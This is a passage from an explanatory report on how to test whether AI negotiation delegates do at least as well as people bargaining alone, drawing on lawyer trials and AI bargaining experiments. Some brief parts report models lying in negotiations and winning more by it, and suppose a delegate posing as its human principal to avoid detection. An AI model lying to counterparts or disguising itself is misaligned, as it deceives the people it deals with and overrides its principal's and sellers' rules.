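The division works because the offer changes the behavior of only some buyers. About 10% would use a delegate even without the offer, and 40% would not use one even with it. The remaining 50% use a delegate only because the evaluator offers it, so the whole access effect must come from them. An average gain of $100 across all buyers therefore means an average gain of $200 for that half. The formula doesn't measure what the other buyers would gain from a delegate, which might be more or less. Statisticians call the buyers who use a delegate because of the offer compliers, and their average gain the complier average causal effect.

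The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Chance alone decided who got access.
- Access made people more likely to use a delegate. If it barely changed use, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the answer becomes wildly uncertain.
- Access changed results only by changing use. This would fail if buyers read the delegate's target price, switched it off and then haggled harder themselves.
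- Nobody does the reverse of what the offer encourages, by using a delegate only when they don't have access through the trial.
- There are no spillovers, meaning that one person's delegate does not change anyone else's result.

Estimating the effect of access requires no assumptions about how people use the delegate, but it does require a fair draw and no spillovers. Spillovers are a real risk in markets. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) found in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* that listed rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years after New York City introduced free lawyers for tenants facing eviction. If car sellers raised their prices because delegates had become common, buyers without delegates would pay more, and the unaided arm would no longer show what people win in a market without delegates.

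The evaluator also needs to define "use." Some players in Zhu and colleagues' games could have let the delegate make one offer and handled the rest themselves. If the evaluator counts only buyers whose deals the delegate accepted, a buyer who used it just for the opening offer counts as a non-user, although that offer may have changed the price. It is safer to count anyone who let the delegate make a move as a user.

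A company deciding whether to provide delegates to its staff would mostly want the access effect, since it can offer a delegate but cannot make people use it. The use effect would be more helpful to a person deciding whether to hand over a particular negotiation, if that person resembles the people who took up the offer.

### What trials of lawyers found

Lawyers are human delegates, and several research teams have randomized access to them. The best-documented trial, reported in Greiner and Pattanayak's *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012), took place at the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run law office. There, 207 people with disputed claims for unemployment benefits asked for help between 2008 and 2010. The bureau offered to represent 78 of them, chosen at random, and the other 129 received contact details for other legal services.

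About 76% of the claimants who received the offer won their cases, compared with 72% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance. After allowing for the claimants' backgrounds, Greiner and Pattanayak estimated that the effect of the offer was between a 6-percentage-point fall in the chance of winning and a 9-point rise.

The offer slowed the cases down. Claimants with an offer waited an average of 53 days for a decision, compared with 37 for the others. Some claimants who eventually won had no benefits coming in while they waited, so a delay of about two weeks harmed them. A trial that recorded only wins and losses would have missed this harm. Greiner and Pattanayak conclude that, in purely financial terms, the people who contacted the bureau might have been better off without the offer.

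More than 90% of the claimants randomly selected for an offer of representation ended up with a representative, but so did about 39% of the others, who found help elsewhere. Greiner and Pattanayak suspect that many of this second group were "Go-Getters", whose energy and persistence would have helped them win with or without a lawyer. Comparing claimants who had a representative with those who did not would have credited the lawyers with the Go-Getters' own abilities. Readers of early drafts pressed for that comparison, but the researchers refused to run it.

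The simple formula divides a difference of about 5 points in the win rate by a gap of about 0.5 in use, which suggests that representation raised the chance of winning by roughly 9 points. Greiner and Pattanayak used a more elaborate model and got a range from −14 to +23 points, which they called too wide to be useful. They estimated the delay more precisely, and that estimate was larger for actual use of representation than for the offer of it.

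The paper gives several possible reasons why the offer made so little difference to the win rate. The judges questioned witnesses themselves and may have helped claimants who came alone. The people who phoned the bureau may also have been unusually capable or had strong cases. Among claimants appealing a refusal of benefits, 65% of those who got no offer won, compared with 47% across Massachusetts. Volunteers in a trial of AI delegates could be unusual in the same way, and a delegate that adds little for people who already bargain well might add more for others.

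Lawyers made a bigger difference in some eviction cases. Seron and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, reported that 22% of represented tenants in New York City's Housing Court had final judgments against them, compared with 51% of unrepresented tenants. Caspi and Rafkin (2024), in *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, ran a larger trial in Memphis, Tennessee, with 307 tenants who were offered a lawyer and 833 who were not. They used the offer to estimate the effect of representation, and found that having a lawyer cut the rate of eviction judgments within 180 days by 22.5 percentage points. The rate among tenants without the offer was 61%.

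Most of that effect depended on a public fund that paid overdue rent, which the lawyers helped tenants apply for. After the fund closed, the estimated effect fell to 8 points, which Caspi and Rafkin could not distinguish from zero. A delegate's results may likewise depend on discounts or other help it finds for its principal, and could change when these run out.

The Memphis trial also covered bargaining outside court, where lawyers seemed to make little difference. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from a survey that only 39% of contacted tenants answered, and response rates differed between the arms. The data on judgments came from court records, which did not depend on tenants replying. A trial of delegates could likewise use platform records or sales contracts instead of asking buyers what they paid.

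The alternative mattered in these trials as well. J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomized evaluations, describes a study in a Massachusetts housing court in which tenants offered full representation were no more likely to keep the right to their homes than tenants who could get a lawyer's help for the day. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) also compared full with limited help, in a district court. Caspi and Rafkin describe the two trials' findings as conflicting and note that neither had an arm without legal help. Such a trial resembles one that compares a delegate with an advisor. It can show whether full representation adds anything to limited help, but not whether either is better than going alone.

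These trials are more useful for designing a comparison than for predicting what an AI delegate would achieve. The unemployment cases could not settle, so the lawyers argued before a judge rather than bargaining.

### Better, or not much worse

Greiner and Pattanayak did not find a significant difference in win rates for unemployment claimants, but this does not show that the offer made no difference. Their range of −6 to +9 points is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

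To meet the floor, a delegate must do at least as well as the principal alone, which is a weaker requirement than doing better. No trial can measure an average exactly, so a delegate exactly as good as its principals will come out slightly behind in about half of all trials, and would fail a test that allowed no shortfall. Evaluators can instead state a margin, the largest average shortfall they will accept, and test whether the delegate is worse by more than that. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority trial.

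Suppose the delegate's estimated effect is a gain of $20, with a 95% confidence interval from −$60 to +$100. The interval includes zero, so the trial has not shown that the delegate is better. If the margin, the largest acceptable average loss, is $75, the trial has shown that the delegate is not unacceptably worse, because the whole interval lies above −$75. It would not have shown this with a margin of $50, because the interval extends below −$50.

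The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, for the same reason they have to choose the alternative beforehand. The margin should also reflect what principals would accept. A buyer might tolerate a $50 shortfall if the delegate saves them an afternoon. But if the score already counts that time, widening the margin to allow for it would count it twice.

Low use makes a non-inferiority test of access too easy to pass. If a delegate leaves each user $300 worse off but access raises use by only 10 percentage points, the average effect of access is −$30, well within a $50 margin. The evaluator should therefore also apply the margin to the effect of use.

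Margins can also add up. If each new delegate only has to come within $50 of the one it replaces, the fifth replacement could be $250 worse than the original even if every replacement passed its test. If some later trials also included people who bargain without a delegate, the results would reveal the decline.

### How many people a trial needs

Results vary widely between negotiations, so a trial needs enough people to detect the average effect. Suppose an evaluator measures surplus share, the fraction of the bargaining range that the principal captures. The evaluator wants to detect an average difference of 0.05, which is $100 on a range as wide as Ana's. Suppose also that shares vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.25.

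The usual choices are a 5% significance level and 80% power. The significance level is the chance of finding a difference when there is none, and power is the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size when it exists. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the bell curve, and the number of people per arm is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² ÷ 0.05² = 392.

About the same number can be enough to show that a delegate is at most 0.05 worse than people negotiating alone, if the two are in fact equally good.

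The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference of 0.025 instead of 0.05 takes four times as many people, or 1,568 per arm. Incomplete use also increases the required sample size, because it shrinks the difference between arms. If using the delegate adds 0.05 but access raises use by only 50 percentage points, the effect of access is 0.025 and the trial again needs 1,568 people per arm.

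People who negotiate together add less information than the same number of people negotiating separately, if their results tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that participants bargain in groups of three, that the draw assigns whole groups to an arm, and that the correlation between the results of people in the same group is 0.2. The evaluator then multiplies the sample by

1 + (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.4,

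which gives about 549 people per arm, or 183 groups. A similar correction applies if several buyers in the same arm share a seller. Rotating the sellers between arms can reduce the number instead, because the evaluator can compare how the same seller fared against delegates and against people, and differences between sellers then largely cancel out.

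## What experiments with AI delegates and unaided people have found

Few experiments on AI negotiation compare people who have an AI delegate with people who bargain alone, and many involve no people. Liang and Xu used only language models in the 2,160 negotiations in the main part of their supply-chain study, and in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) AI buyers haggle with AI sellers over real consumer products. Such studies can rank models against each other or against a theoretical ideal, but they can't show whether a delegate does better than its principal would have done alone. The chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closest to testing that.

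### The chip-trading game

Each of the three players starts with ten chips in each of four colours. Everyone values a green chip at $0.50. The value of a red, blue or purple chip differs from player to player, and players know only their own values. If a blue chip is worth $0.30 to one player and $0.80 to another, both can gain from a trade. On each turn, one player offers chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random. The game lasts nine turns, three for each player.

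The researchers score a group by dividing its total gain by the largest total gain possible with those chips. A score of 0.5 means the group achieved half of the possible gain. They divide each player's gain by the same maximum, so the three players' scores add up to the group's score.

The 243 participants formed 81 groups, and each group played one game with access to an advisor, one with a coach and one with a delegate. All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A player who handed a turn to the delegate could read its reasoning but could not veto its move. Participants received $10 plus a bonus that depended on their surplus and averaged $4.50.

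### What access to the delegate added

| | Group score | Difference from people without AI | p-value | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 0.537 | | | |
| Access to the advisor | 0.543 | 0.006 | 0.888 | 1.00 |
| Access to the coach | 0.563 | 0.026 | 0.506 | 1.00 |
| Access to the delegate | 0.621 | 0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect. The p-value for the delegate was 0.033, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But Zhu and colleagues tested three kinds of AI help, which gave them three chances of a false positive. To correct for this, they multiplied the smallest of the three p-values, the delegate's, by three. The result, 0.10, is above the threshold, and they call the gain "suggestive."

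For an individual player, the access effect was 0.028, which is a rise from 0.179 to 0.207, or about 16%. Its p-value was 0.067 before correction and 0.20 after. About 64.6% of players with access let the delegate make at least one offer, and nobody in the comparison group had a delegate, so the use effect is

0.028 ÷ 0.646 = 0.043.

The researchers point out that the delegate is the only kind of help with a positive trend at every level of analysis. The agreement between levels adds no evidence, because the group, individual and use effects express one finding on different scales. The individual effect of 0.028 is the group effect of 0.084 divided by three, and the use effect is the individual effect divided by 0.646.

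To meet the floor, though, a delegate only has to do no worse than the principal would have done alone. The individual access effect had a standard error of 0.015, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.001 to +0.057. If the comparison group is fair, even the low end of that interval would mean that the average player with access to a delegate lost almost nothing. The delegate would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.01, about 6% of the unaided score, although nobody set such a margin in advance.

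### A comparison group from an earlier study

The experiment randomized only the order of the three kinds of help and did not randomly assign people to play without AI. The results for people without AI come from a study by some of the same researchers, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2025.

Zhu and colleagues say they checked that recruitment, pay and the rules of the game matched those of the earlier study, and they warn readers to treat comparisons with the earlier group cautiously. However, the two papers give different accounts of the earlier group's pay. Zhu and colleagues describe it as $10 plus a bonus in both studies, while Qian and colleagues report paying $4 plus the surplus from one of two games, chosen at random. Participants in the earlier study also had less practice, because they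 played two games instead of three.

The size of the earlier sample is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues count 216 people in 72 groups. Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people but divided them among three versions of the game, with 24 groups in each, and only one version used four colours of chips. The groups in that version averaged 0.54, which matches the 0.537 in the later paper. The comparison sample is therefore probably 24 groups, or 72 people. If the later analysis treated it as 72 groups, the reported standard errors are too small.

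Dropouts could also have shifted the results. The later study recruited 324 people and analysed 243, because it discarded a whole group whenever one member failed to finish. Those who finished did not differ significantly from the others in their trust in AI or their experience with similar games, but nobody could check whether they were better traders.

Simulations give another reason to doubt that the delegate's skill explains the whole 0.084. When Gemini made every move for all three players, groups averaged 0.595. Groups of people with access to the delegate averaged 0.621, even though people made about half of the offers themselves. The difference is small enough to be chance. But if the delegate raises scores by making better offers than people do, groups that used it for half of their offers should not outscore groups that used it for all of them.

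The comparison between the delegate and the advisor is much sounder, because the same people played both games in random order. Groups scored 0.078 higher with access to the delegate than with access to the advisor. This result is useful to a person who already takes advice from an AI, but it doesn't show what anyone would have won alone.

### The "human filter"

After the three games, participants said which kind of help they would choose if they played again. The advisor was the most popular, with 44%, while 21% wanted no AI, only 19% chose the delegate and 15% chose the coach. The instructions had deliberately left out that the AI traded better than people, so participants had little reason to give up control. One who preferred the advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

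Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's higher scores to what they call a human filter. Since the same model powered all three kinds of help, they argue, the differences must come from what people did with its suggestions. The delegate's offers went to the other players without anyone changing them. Players who asked the advisor for an offer sent it unchanged 71% of the time, and when they did change it, they made the trade smaller more often than larger. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of players revised an offer after its feedback, and when it commented on whether to accept someone else's offer, players kept to their original decision 96% of the time. People tended to prefer small, even swaps, such as one chip for one chip, which leave some possible gains unclaimed.

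The trades only partly fit this explanation. The table shows how many trades players accepted and the average combined gain to the two parties per trade.

| | Trades from AI-assisted offers | Average gain | Trades from people's own offers | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor games | 158 | $3.20 | 157 | $2.68 |
| Delegate games | 160 | $3.29 | 186 | $3.11 |

Offers made with AI help led to almost the same number of trades in both kinds of game, and those trades created similar total value, about $506 in the advisor games and $526 in the delegate games. Trades that people proposed by themselves created about $420 in the advisor games and $578 in the delegate games. So nearly nine-tenths of the difference in total value came from offers made without the AI, which a filter on the AI's suggestions can't directly explain.

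Zhu and colleagues attribute it to spillovers, arguing that the delegate's bold offers improved trading for everybody, including players who made their own offers. This is plausible, because each trade changes who holds which chips and reveals something about what the traders value. But the advisor games had just as many good AI-assisted trades, and people's own offers did not improve there.

### Why people who declined the delegate did well

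In the delegate games, players who never let the delegate make an offer averaged 0.218. Players who used it averaged 0.201, and the people in the earlier study averaged 0.179. Half of the access effect therefore came from people who didn't use the delegate:

0.646 × (0.201 − 0.179) + 0.354 × (0.218 − 0.179) = 0.014 + 0.014 = 0.028.

This could be a spillover effect, if the non-users were ordinary traders who benefited from other players' delegates, or a selection effect, if they were better traders who would have scored 0.218 anyway. The two explanations imply very different things about the delegate.

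| | If only spillovers are at work | If only selection is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users, had nobody had a delegate | 0.179 | 0.218 |
| Users, had nobody had a delegate | 0.179 | 0.158 |
| Users' actual score | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Users' gain | 0.022 | 0.043 |

If selection explains everything, the use effect of 0.043 is right, and the delegate helped weaker traders a good deal. If spillovers explain everything, users gained only half as much. In both cases users did better than they would have in a game without delegates, so the delegate meets the floor by that comparison. In the spillover case, however, users would have earned 0.218 by playing alone while the others kept their delegates. That is 0.017 more than they earned with a delegate, so the delegate fails by this second comparison.

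Zhu and colleagues think selection explains at least part of the non-users' success. Players who declined the advisor scored slightly below the earlier group, although they too traded with people who were using a good AI. The researchers also found no sign that players earned more when the others used their delegates more often. Participants who said they would rather have no AI reported less mental effort than the others, and players who reported less effort tended to score higher. But the participants who preferred no AI were also the least confident before the games, which points against selection. They rated themselves 3.63 out of 5, compared with at least 4 for those who preferred some form of AI.

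Luck could also have affected who used the delegate. Players decided turn by turn whether to use it, so someone whose first few trades went well may never have felt the need. The non-users' advantage over the earlier group was not statistically significant after correction either (p = 0.16), so some of it may be noise.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving only one randomly chosen player in each group a delegate and requiring that player to use it. Comparing that player's score with the score of a player in a group without delegates would show what the delegate wins for its principal. The other two players' scores would show the spillovers. Zhu and colleagues also recommend that future studies require some randomly chosen players to delegate.

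### People, language models and Bayesian agents in separate groups

Qian and colleagues compared people with AI in the same trading game, but never had people play against AI. After the 216 participants played, the researchers reran each game from the same starting position with three copies of a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then reran it with three Bayesian agents, programs they wrote for this game.

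A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values that the other players might place on their chips, with a probability for each. For every possible offer, it calculates

expected gain = its own gain if someone accepts × probability that someone accepts,

and it makes the offer with the highest result. It would rather propose a trade that earns $3 with a 40% chance of acceptance, worth $1.20 on average, than one that earns $1 with a 90% chance, worth $0.90. After each reply it strikes out the values that don't fit. If a player turns down ten red chips for eight blue ones, for example, the agent rules out any values that would have made the trade profitable for that player.

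| Share of the possible gain | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Bayesian agents | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o did about as well as people, with no statistically significant differences in performance, but it traded quite differently. In the three-colour game, its typical successful offer gave away 1.6 chips for every chip it received, while people's was an even swap. GPT-4o's successful offers earned it $0.44 on average, compared with $1.21 for people and $3.17 for the Bayesian agents, though other players often turned the Bayesian agents down. In the two-colour game, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of $0.31 on each offer that was accepted, despite instructions to propose only profitable trades.

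GPT-4o's generosity didn't put it at a disadvantage because it was trading with copies of itself, which were generous in return. A group's total doesn't depend on how the two sides of a trade divide the gain, so the concessions didn't affect the score. They would reduce a principal's gains if the delegate faced tougher bargainers. Qian and colleagues warn that such a model could systematically give away too much in competitive negotiations. Since every group contained only one kind of player, the results can't show whether one person would have gained by sending GPT-4o to trade with two other people.

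The study also bears on whether matching a principal's results makes a delegate faithful. Many participants said afterwards that they had tried to trade fairly or for mutual benefit, even though they were strangers and the game paid them only for their own gains. A Bayesian agent would have won more for these people, but by making demands that some of them would not have wanted to make.

Both language models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Results also depend on the instructions. Qian and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and another small model with their own prompts. Both did worse than people, and about 90% of their offers swapped one chip for one chip. With Zhu and colleagues' prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.595 in simulation, above the human average. Evidence that a delegate meets the floor therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested.

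### Business students against GPT-5

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a separate project based mainly at Yale, used exercises from business school negotiation courses. The two sides exchange written messages for up to six rounds, whereas chip trading involves no conversation. The project mainly ranks language models, but it also collected results from students who had just finished a negotiation course.

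In one exercise, 23 pairs of students negotiated a job offer with several terms, such as salary and start date. The two sides cared about different terms, so both could gain by trading one for another. The students achieved 87% of the largest possible joint surplus, and pairs of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, achieved 96%. Several other models did significantly worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 80% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 75%. When the researchers added private steps in which the model tracked the offers so far and planned its next move, none of the models did significantly worse than the students.

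The comparison somewhat favors the models, because most of them had to reach a valid deal in six out of six attempts at the same exercise to enter the study. Also, joint surplus measures how well two negotiators cooperate, but a principal cares mostly about their own share of it.

Students also bargained directly against GPT-5. In the first of these exercises, they negotiated the price of a property, with a bargaining range of $200,000. GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the range and the students 39.7%. The students always played the seller, though. If student buyers would also have taken 60% from student sellers, GPT-5 did no better than they would have.

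In the second exercise, a hiring negotiation, students and GPT-5 each played both roles equally often, which allows a rough test of the floor. When two students negotiate, their shares of the surplus must add up to 100%, so the average student gets 50% across the two roles. GPT-5 got 46.2% against students. This suggests that the average student would have received a slightly smaller share by sending GPT-5 to negotiate with another student than by negotiating in person.

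The estimate comes from only 40 negotiations, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's share runs from about 37% to 55.5%. The delegate could therefore be a little better than the students or much worse, and the result would not pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of five percentage points. The amount GPT-5 wins also depends on the total surplus, not just its share. If GPT-5 found deals with a total surplus 10% larger than two students would have found, its 46.2% would be worth slightly more than half of the students' total.

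Both estimates also leave out the negotiations that ended without a deal: 7 of 89 property sessions and 4 of 55 hiring sessions. GPT-5 was the students' opponent in these exercises, with its own instructions and goals, so the results don't measure how well it would have understood and followed a student's wishes.

These students are a demanding comparison, since most people have never taken a negotiation course. The students had also received extra coaching, just before the hiring exercise, on the kind of trade-offs it required. A model that roughly matches them might do considerably better than an ordinary job candidate, but *PieArena* included no untrained participants, so it can't confirm this.

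The project also used an automated judge to count lies, and its counts agreed fairly well with those of human readers. It found about 40 lies per 100 messages from Gemini 3 Pro and about 34 from GPT-5.2. When models negotiated with each other, the one that lied more tended to get a larger share, although the effect was modest. Part of a delegate's advantage over its principal could therefore come from bluffs that the principal would have refused to make.

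### Trials with real sellers

No field trial seems to have reported results yet for both AI delegates and unaided people bargaining at the same time over real purchases, bills or salaries. Project Deal involved real goods, but AI agents did the bargaining in all four of its runs, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated for them. That study includes human negotiations for comparison, but it took place in an experimental marketplace.

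One registered trial has much of the right design. Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, planned 2,000 contacts between buyers and real sellers on Xianyu, the Chinese second-hand platform, between December 2025 and April 2026. The 100 participants act as buyers. For each type of product, a participant picks four listings at random, and a computer randomly assigns one listing to each of four conditions:

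- The buyer bargains without AI.
- The buyer gets information from an AI but writes the messages.
- The AI also writes the messages, and the buyer sends them unedited.
- The AI also writes the messages, and the buyer can edit them.

Each condition covers 500 contacts. The registration lists the trial as ongoing and gives no results.

Unlike the chip-trading study, this trial includes people who bargain without AI in the same market and months, with randomly assigned sellers. Sending unedited AI messages is close to delegation, although a person still sends them. Comparing unedited with edited messages would also test the human filter outside the laboratory.

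The main outcome is the discount, which is

(posted price − negotiated price) ÷ posted price.

In Deng's trial, a phone listed at 1,000 yuan and negotiated down to 900 counts as a 10% discount. If the seller doesn't lower the price, the discount is zero. Deng also counts bargaining as effective if it produces a counteroffer below the listed price. Neither measure requires the buyer to complete the purchase, so the trial can show whether AI gets sellers to lower their prices, but not whether the buyer ends up with something worth the money.

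What participants learn in one condition could affect their results in another. A buyer who has just seen the AI's estimate of what a used phone is worth may bargain harder for the next phone without AI. This would inflate the unaided results and understate the AI's contribution. Varying the order would not remove the problem, but an analyst could limit it by looking separately at the contacts participants made before seeing any AI information about the product.

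If the contacts are independent, 500 in each condition give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations between any two conditions. If discounts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that difference is 1.8 points, or 18 yuan on the 1,000-yuan phone.

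## How people on the other side treat an AI delegate

A seller may bargain differently if they know the buyer is an AI. Suppose the seller of Ana's car would accept $11,200 from a buyer who seems to be a person, but would hold out for $11,500 from an AI. Compared with Ana's own price of $11,400, the delegate would pay $200 less if the seller didn't know it was an AI and $100 more if the seller did. A trial that hides the delegate, as Zhu and colleagues did in their chip-trading games, would record only the $200 saving.

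The seller's reaction to the delegate affects what Ana pays, so she has no reason to isolate the delegate's skill. Medical researchers do want to isolate what a drug does, so they often keep patients and doctors from knowing who is taking the real drug. This practice, called blinding, stops people's expectations from influencing the result.

### What an AI label costs

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured how people react to the AI label alone. They had 2,234 Americans bargain online in groups of three and told each player that each opponent was either a human or an AI, though people made every decision. The players didn't know their own labels, so any difference in earnings had to come from how the others treated them.

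In each round, the three players had two minutes to split 12 points. They proposed splits on a shared grid, and a deal became final once at least two of them had stayed on the same split for ten seconds. Two players could agree without the third, who then got nothing. Each point was worth £0.255 at the start and steadily lost value. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each player received a bonus based on one round picked at random.

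In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled as human. Players who faced one opponent with each label opened by offering the supposed human about 3.3 of the 12 points and the supposed AI about 2.5.

Godazgar and colleagues found that AI-labelled players joined the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for human-labelled players. AI-labelled players also earned less, even when all three players agreed. Exclusion explained only 29% of the earnings gap, and the rest came from worse terms in the deals they did join. There was little sign that the gap narrowed over the ten rounds.

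The 18% figure compares players in the same groups, where one player's loss is partly another's gain. The floor instead requires comparing a player labeled as an AI with a player labeled as human who faces the same kinds of opponents. Godazgar and colleagues report averages for each type of group, which make this comparison possible.

| Labels of the two opponents | Earnings with a human label | Earnings with an AI label | Difference |
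|---|---|---|---|
| Both human | £0.805 | £0.659 | −18% |
| One human, one AI | £0.882 | £0.756 | −14% |
| Both AI | £0.873 | £0.768 | −12% |

The first row is closest to a person sending a delegate to bargain with other people, and the loss there is again 18%. The penalty looks smaller when more of the opponents have AI labels, but the differences between the rows could be due to chance.

Half of the groups read that the AI players were independent agents, and the other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The researchers expected people to treat an AI better if it represented someone, but the gap was £0.160 a round with the first description and £0.148 with the second. The study narrowly failed to rule out a difference of £0.07 between the two descriptions, which is nearly half the gap, so the wording may still matter somewhat.

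### When a person receives the AI's earnings

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) used a real AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and varied who was paid rather than how it described the AI. At the University of Osaka, 78 participants, most of them undergraduates, played ten rounds of a two-player bargaining game over 100 points. The first player makes an offer, the second can reject it and make a counteroffer, and the first can reject that and make a final offer. Each rejection cuts the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%.

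One group of 26 participants bargained with each other. Another 26 bargained with an AI whose points went to nobody. The last 26 also bargained with an AI, but each had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI had earned against someone else, instead of their own earnings. The AI's points could therefore become another participant's pay, though the researchers left participants to work this out from the payment rule.

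| | Human opponent | AI, points go to nobody | AI, points may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer to the opponent | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Share who accepted an opening offer below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered the AI about 8% less than they offered a person. The chance that another participant would receive the AI's points didn't change the average offer, but it did change how people responded to the AI's own offers. GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40 points and kept 60, and people rejected these offers far less often when rejection could cost another participant money.

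This made the AI a strong first mover. It kept about 59 points on average and people accepted 97.7% of its opening offers, so it earned roughly 58 points a round. People who moved first against other people earned 51.4. A recognised delegate can therefore earn more than a person would when it makes the opening offer, at least in this game. When the other side opened, it offered the AI less than it would have offered a person.

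The two experiments agree on opening offers but differ on what people accepted, and the rules of the games may explain why. Anyone who rejected the AI's offer in Osaka lost money and could cost another participant money too. In the three-player game, someone who disliked an AI's terms could make a deal with the third player and lose nothing. The Osaka evidence is also weaker, because its acceptance rates come from only 102 to 129 answers in each group of 26 people. The simplest test treats those answers as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

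A larger experiment found a similar pattern in offers. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) let an early version of ChatGPT decide for real participants, whose pay depended on its choices. People proposing a split of 10 units, which the other side could reject, offered 4.81 to a person deciding alone and 4.53 to a person whose answer would come from ChatGPT. They also demanded slightly more when ChatGPT made the offer than when a person did. So people aren't reliably more willing to accept an AI's terms when a human benefits from them.

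### Hidden and suspected delegates

Some participants in Dvorak and colleagues' study knew only that the other person might have delegated to an AI. They treated that person about as well as they would treat someone who was definitely deciding alone, even though they expected many people to delegate. The penalty therefore seems to depend on knowing, rather than merely suspecting, that an AI is involved.

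Hiding the fact that a delegate is an AI could be difficult in a real negotiation. Independent raters usually couldn't tell ChatGPT's decisions from people's, but in most of the games they did better than chance once they also read its written reasons, and a delegate that negotiates by email has to write a lot. Newer models may write more like people, so these detection rates are probably out of date.

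Disclosure can also reduce cooperation when the AI behaves well. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a research review, describes a 2019 experiment in which a cooperative bot won less cooperation once people knew it was a bot. But in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, a study with 1,152 participants, people cooperated with AI agents that acted fairly about as often as they cooperated with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents designed always to cooperate. A delegate's bargaining style may therefore affect how much disclosure reduces cooperation.

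### From a penalty to a failed test

Suppose a delegate wins 10% more surplus than its principal would when nobody recognises it, and that recognition costs it the full 18%. Its result, as a multiple of the unaided result, is

1.10 × 0.82 = 0.902,

which is about 10% below the floor. To break even, the delegate would have to win 22% more than its principal when unrecognised, because 1 ÷ 0.82 is about 1.22.

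The penalty applies to the surplus, not the price. Ana's delegate wins $800 when the seller thinks it is a person. With the penalty it would win 82% of that, or $656, which is still more than the $600 she would win alone. A delegate that won only $660 before the penalty would end up with $541 and fail.

We can't learn much from either result about whether the delegate is faithful. In Godazgar and colleagues' game, the players labeled as AI were people bargaining for themselves, and the label still cost them money. A delegate could avoid the penalty by posing as Ana, but if she wants it to be honest or to follow a marketplace's rules, it would have to disobey her to get the better price.

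The 18% penalty may vary between negotiations. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined studies that compared how people treat artificial and human partners who perform equally well. People were less generous to artificial partners by 0.65 standard deviations. In economic games where each player has to anticipate the other's moves, the difference was only 0.09 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Most of these studies predate today's AI agents. If the penalty comes mainly from weaker generosity, it should matter less with a car dealer, who wouldn't have given Ana a discount out of kindness anyway.

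The penalty in the three-player game could also be larger than in a market. The labels stayed on the screen throughout, and the researchers excluded people who couldn't identify them at the end, whereas a busy seller might not notice or care. Players could exchange only proposed splits, so an AI-labelled player couldn't explain an offer or build trust. The other two players also lost nothing by leaving out the AI, whereas a seller who turns away the only interested buyer loses the sale.

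The penalty could be larger in a market if sellers learn that delegates give in easily. Qian and colleagues suggest that people who recognise an AI prone to concessions may rationally bargain harder against it. An unrecognised delegate would avoid this, so its advantage over a disclosed one could grow as sellers gain experience.

### Sellers that turn AI buyers away

Some sellers block AI buyers. Since February 2026, eBay's terms have prohibited "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and similar tools unless it gives permission, according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own, and that the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout. The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete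 purchases. These rules mostly concern goods at posted prices, so they don't show how often a seller who haggles would refuse an AI.

When an AI delegate identifies itself, the other side can more easily refuse to deal with it. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes a dispute over Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to make the assistant send an identifying code, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

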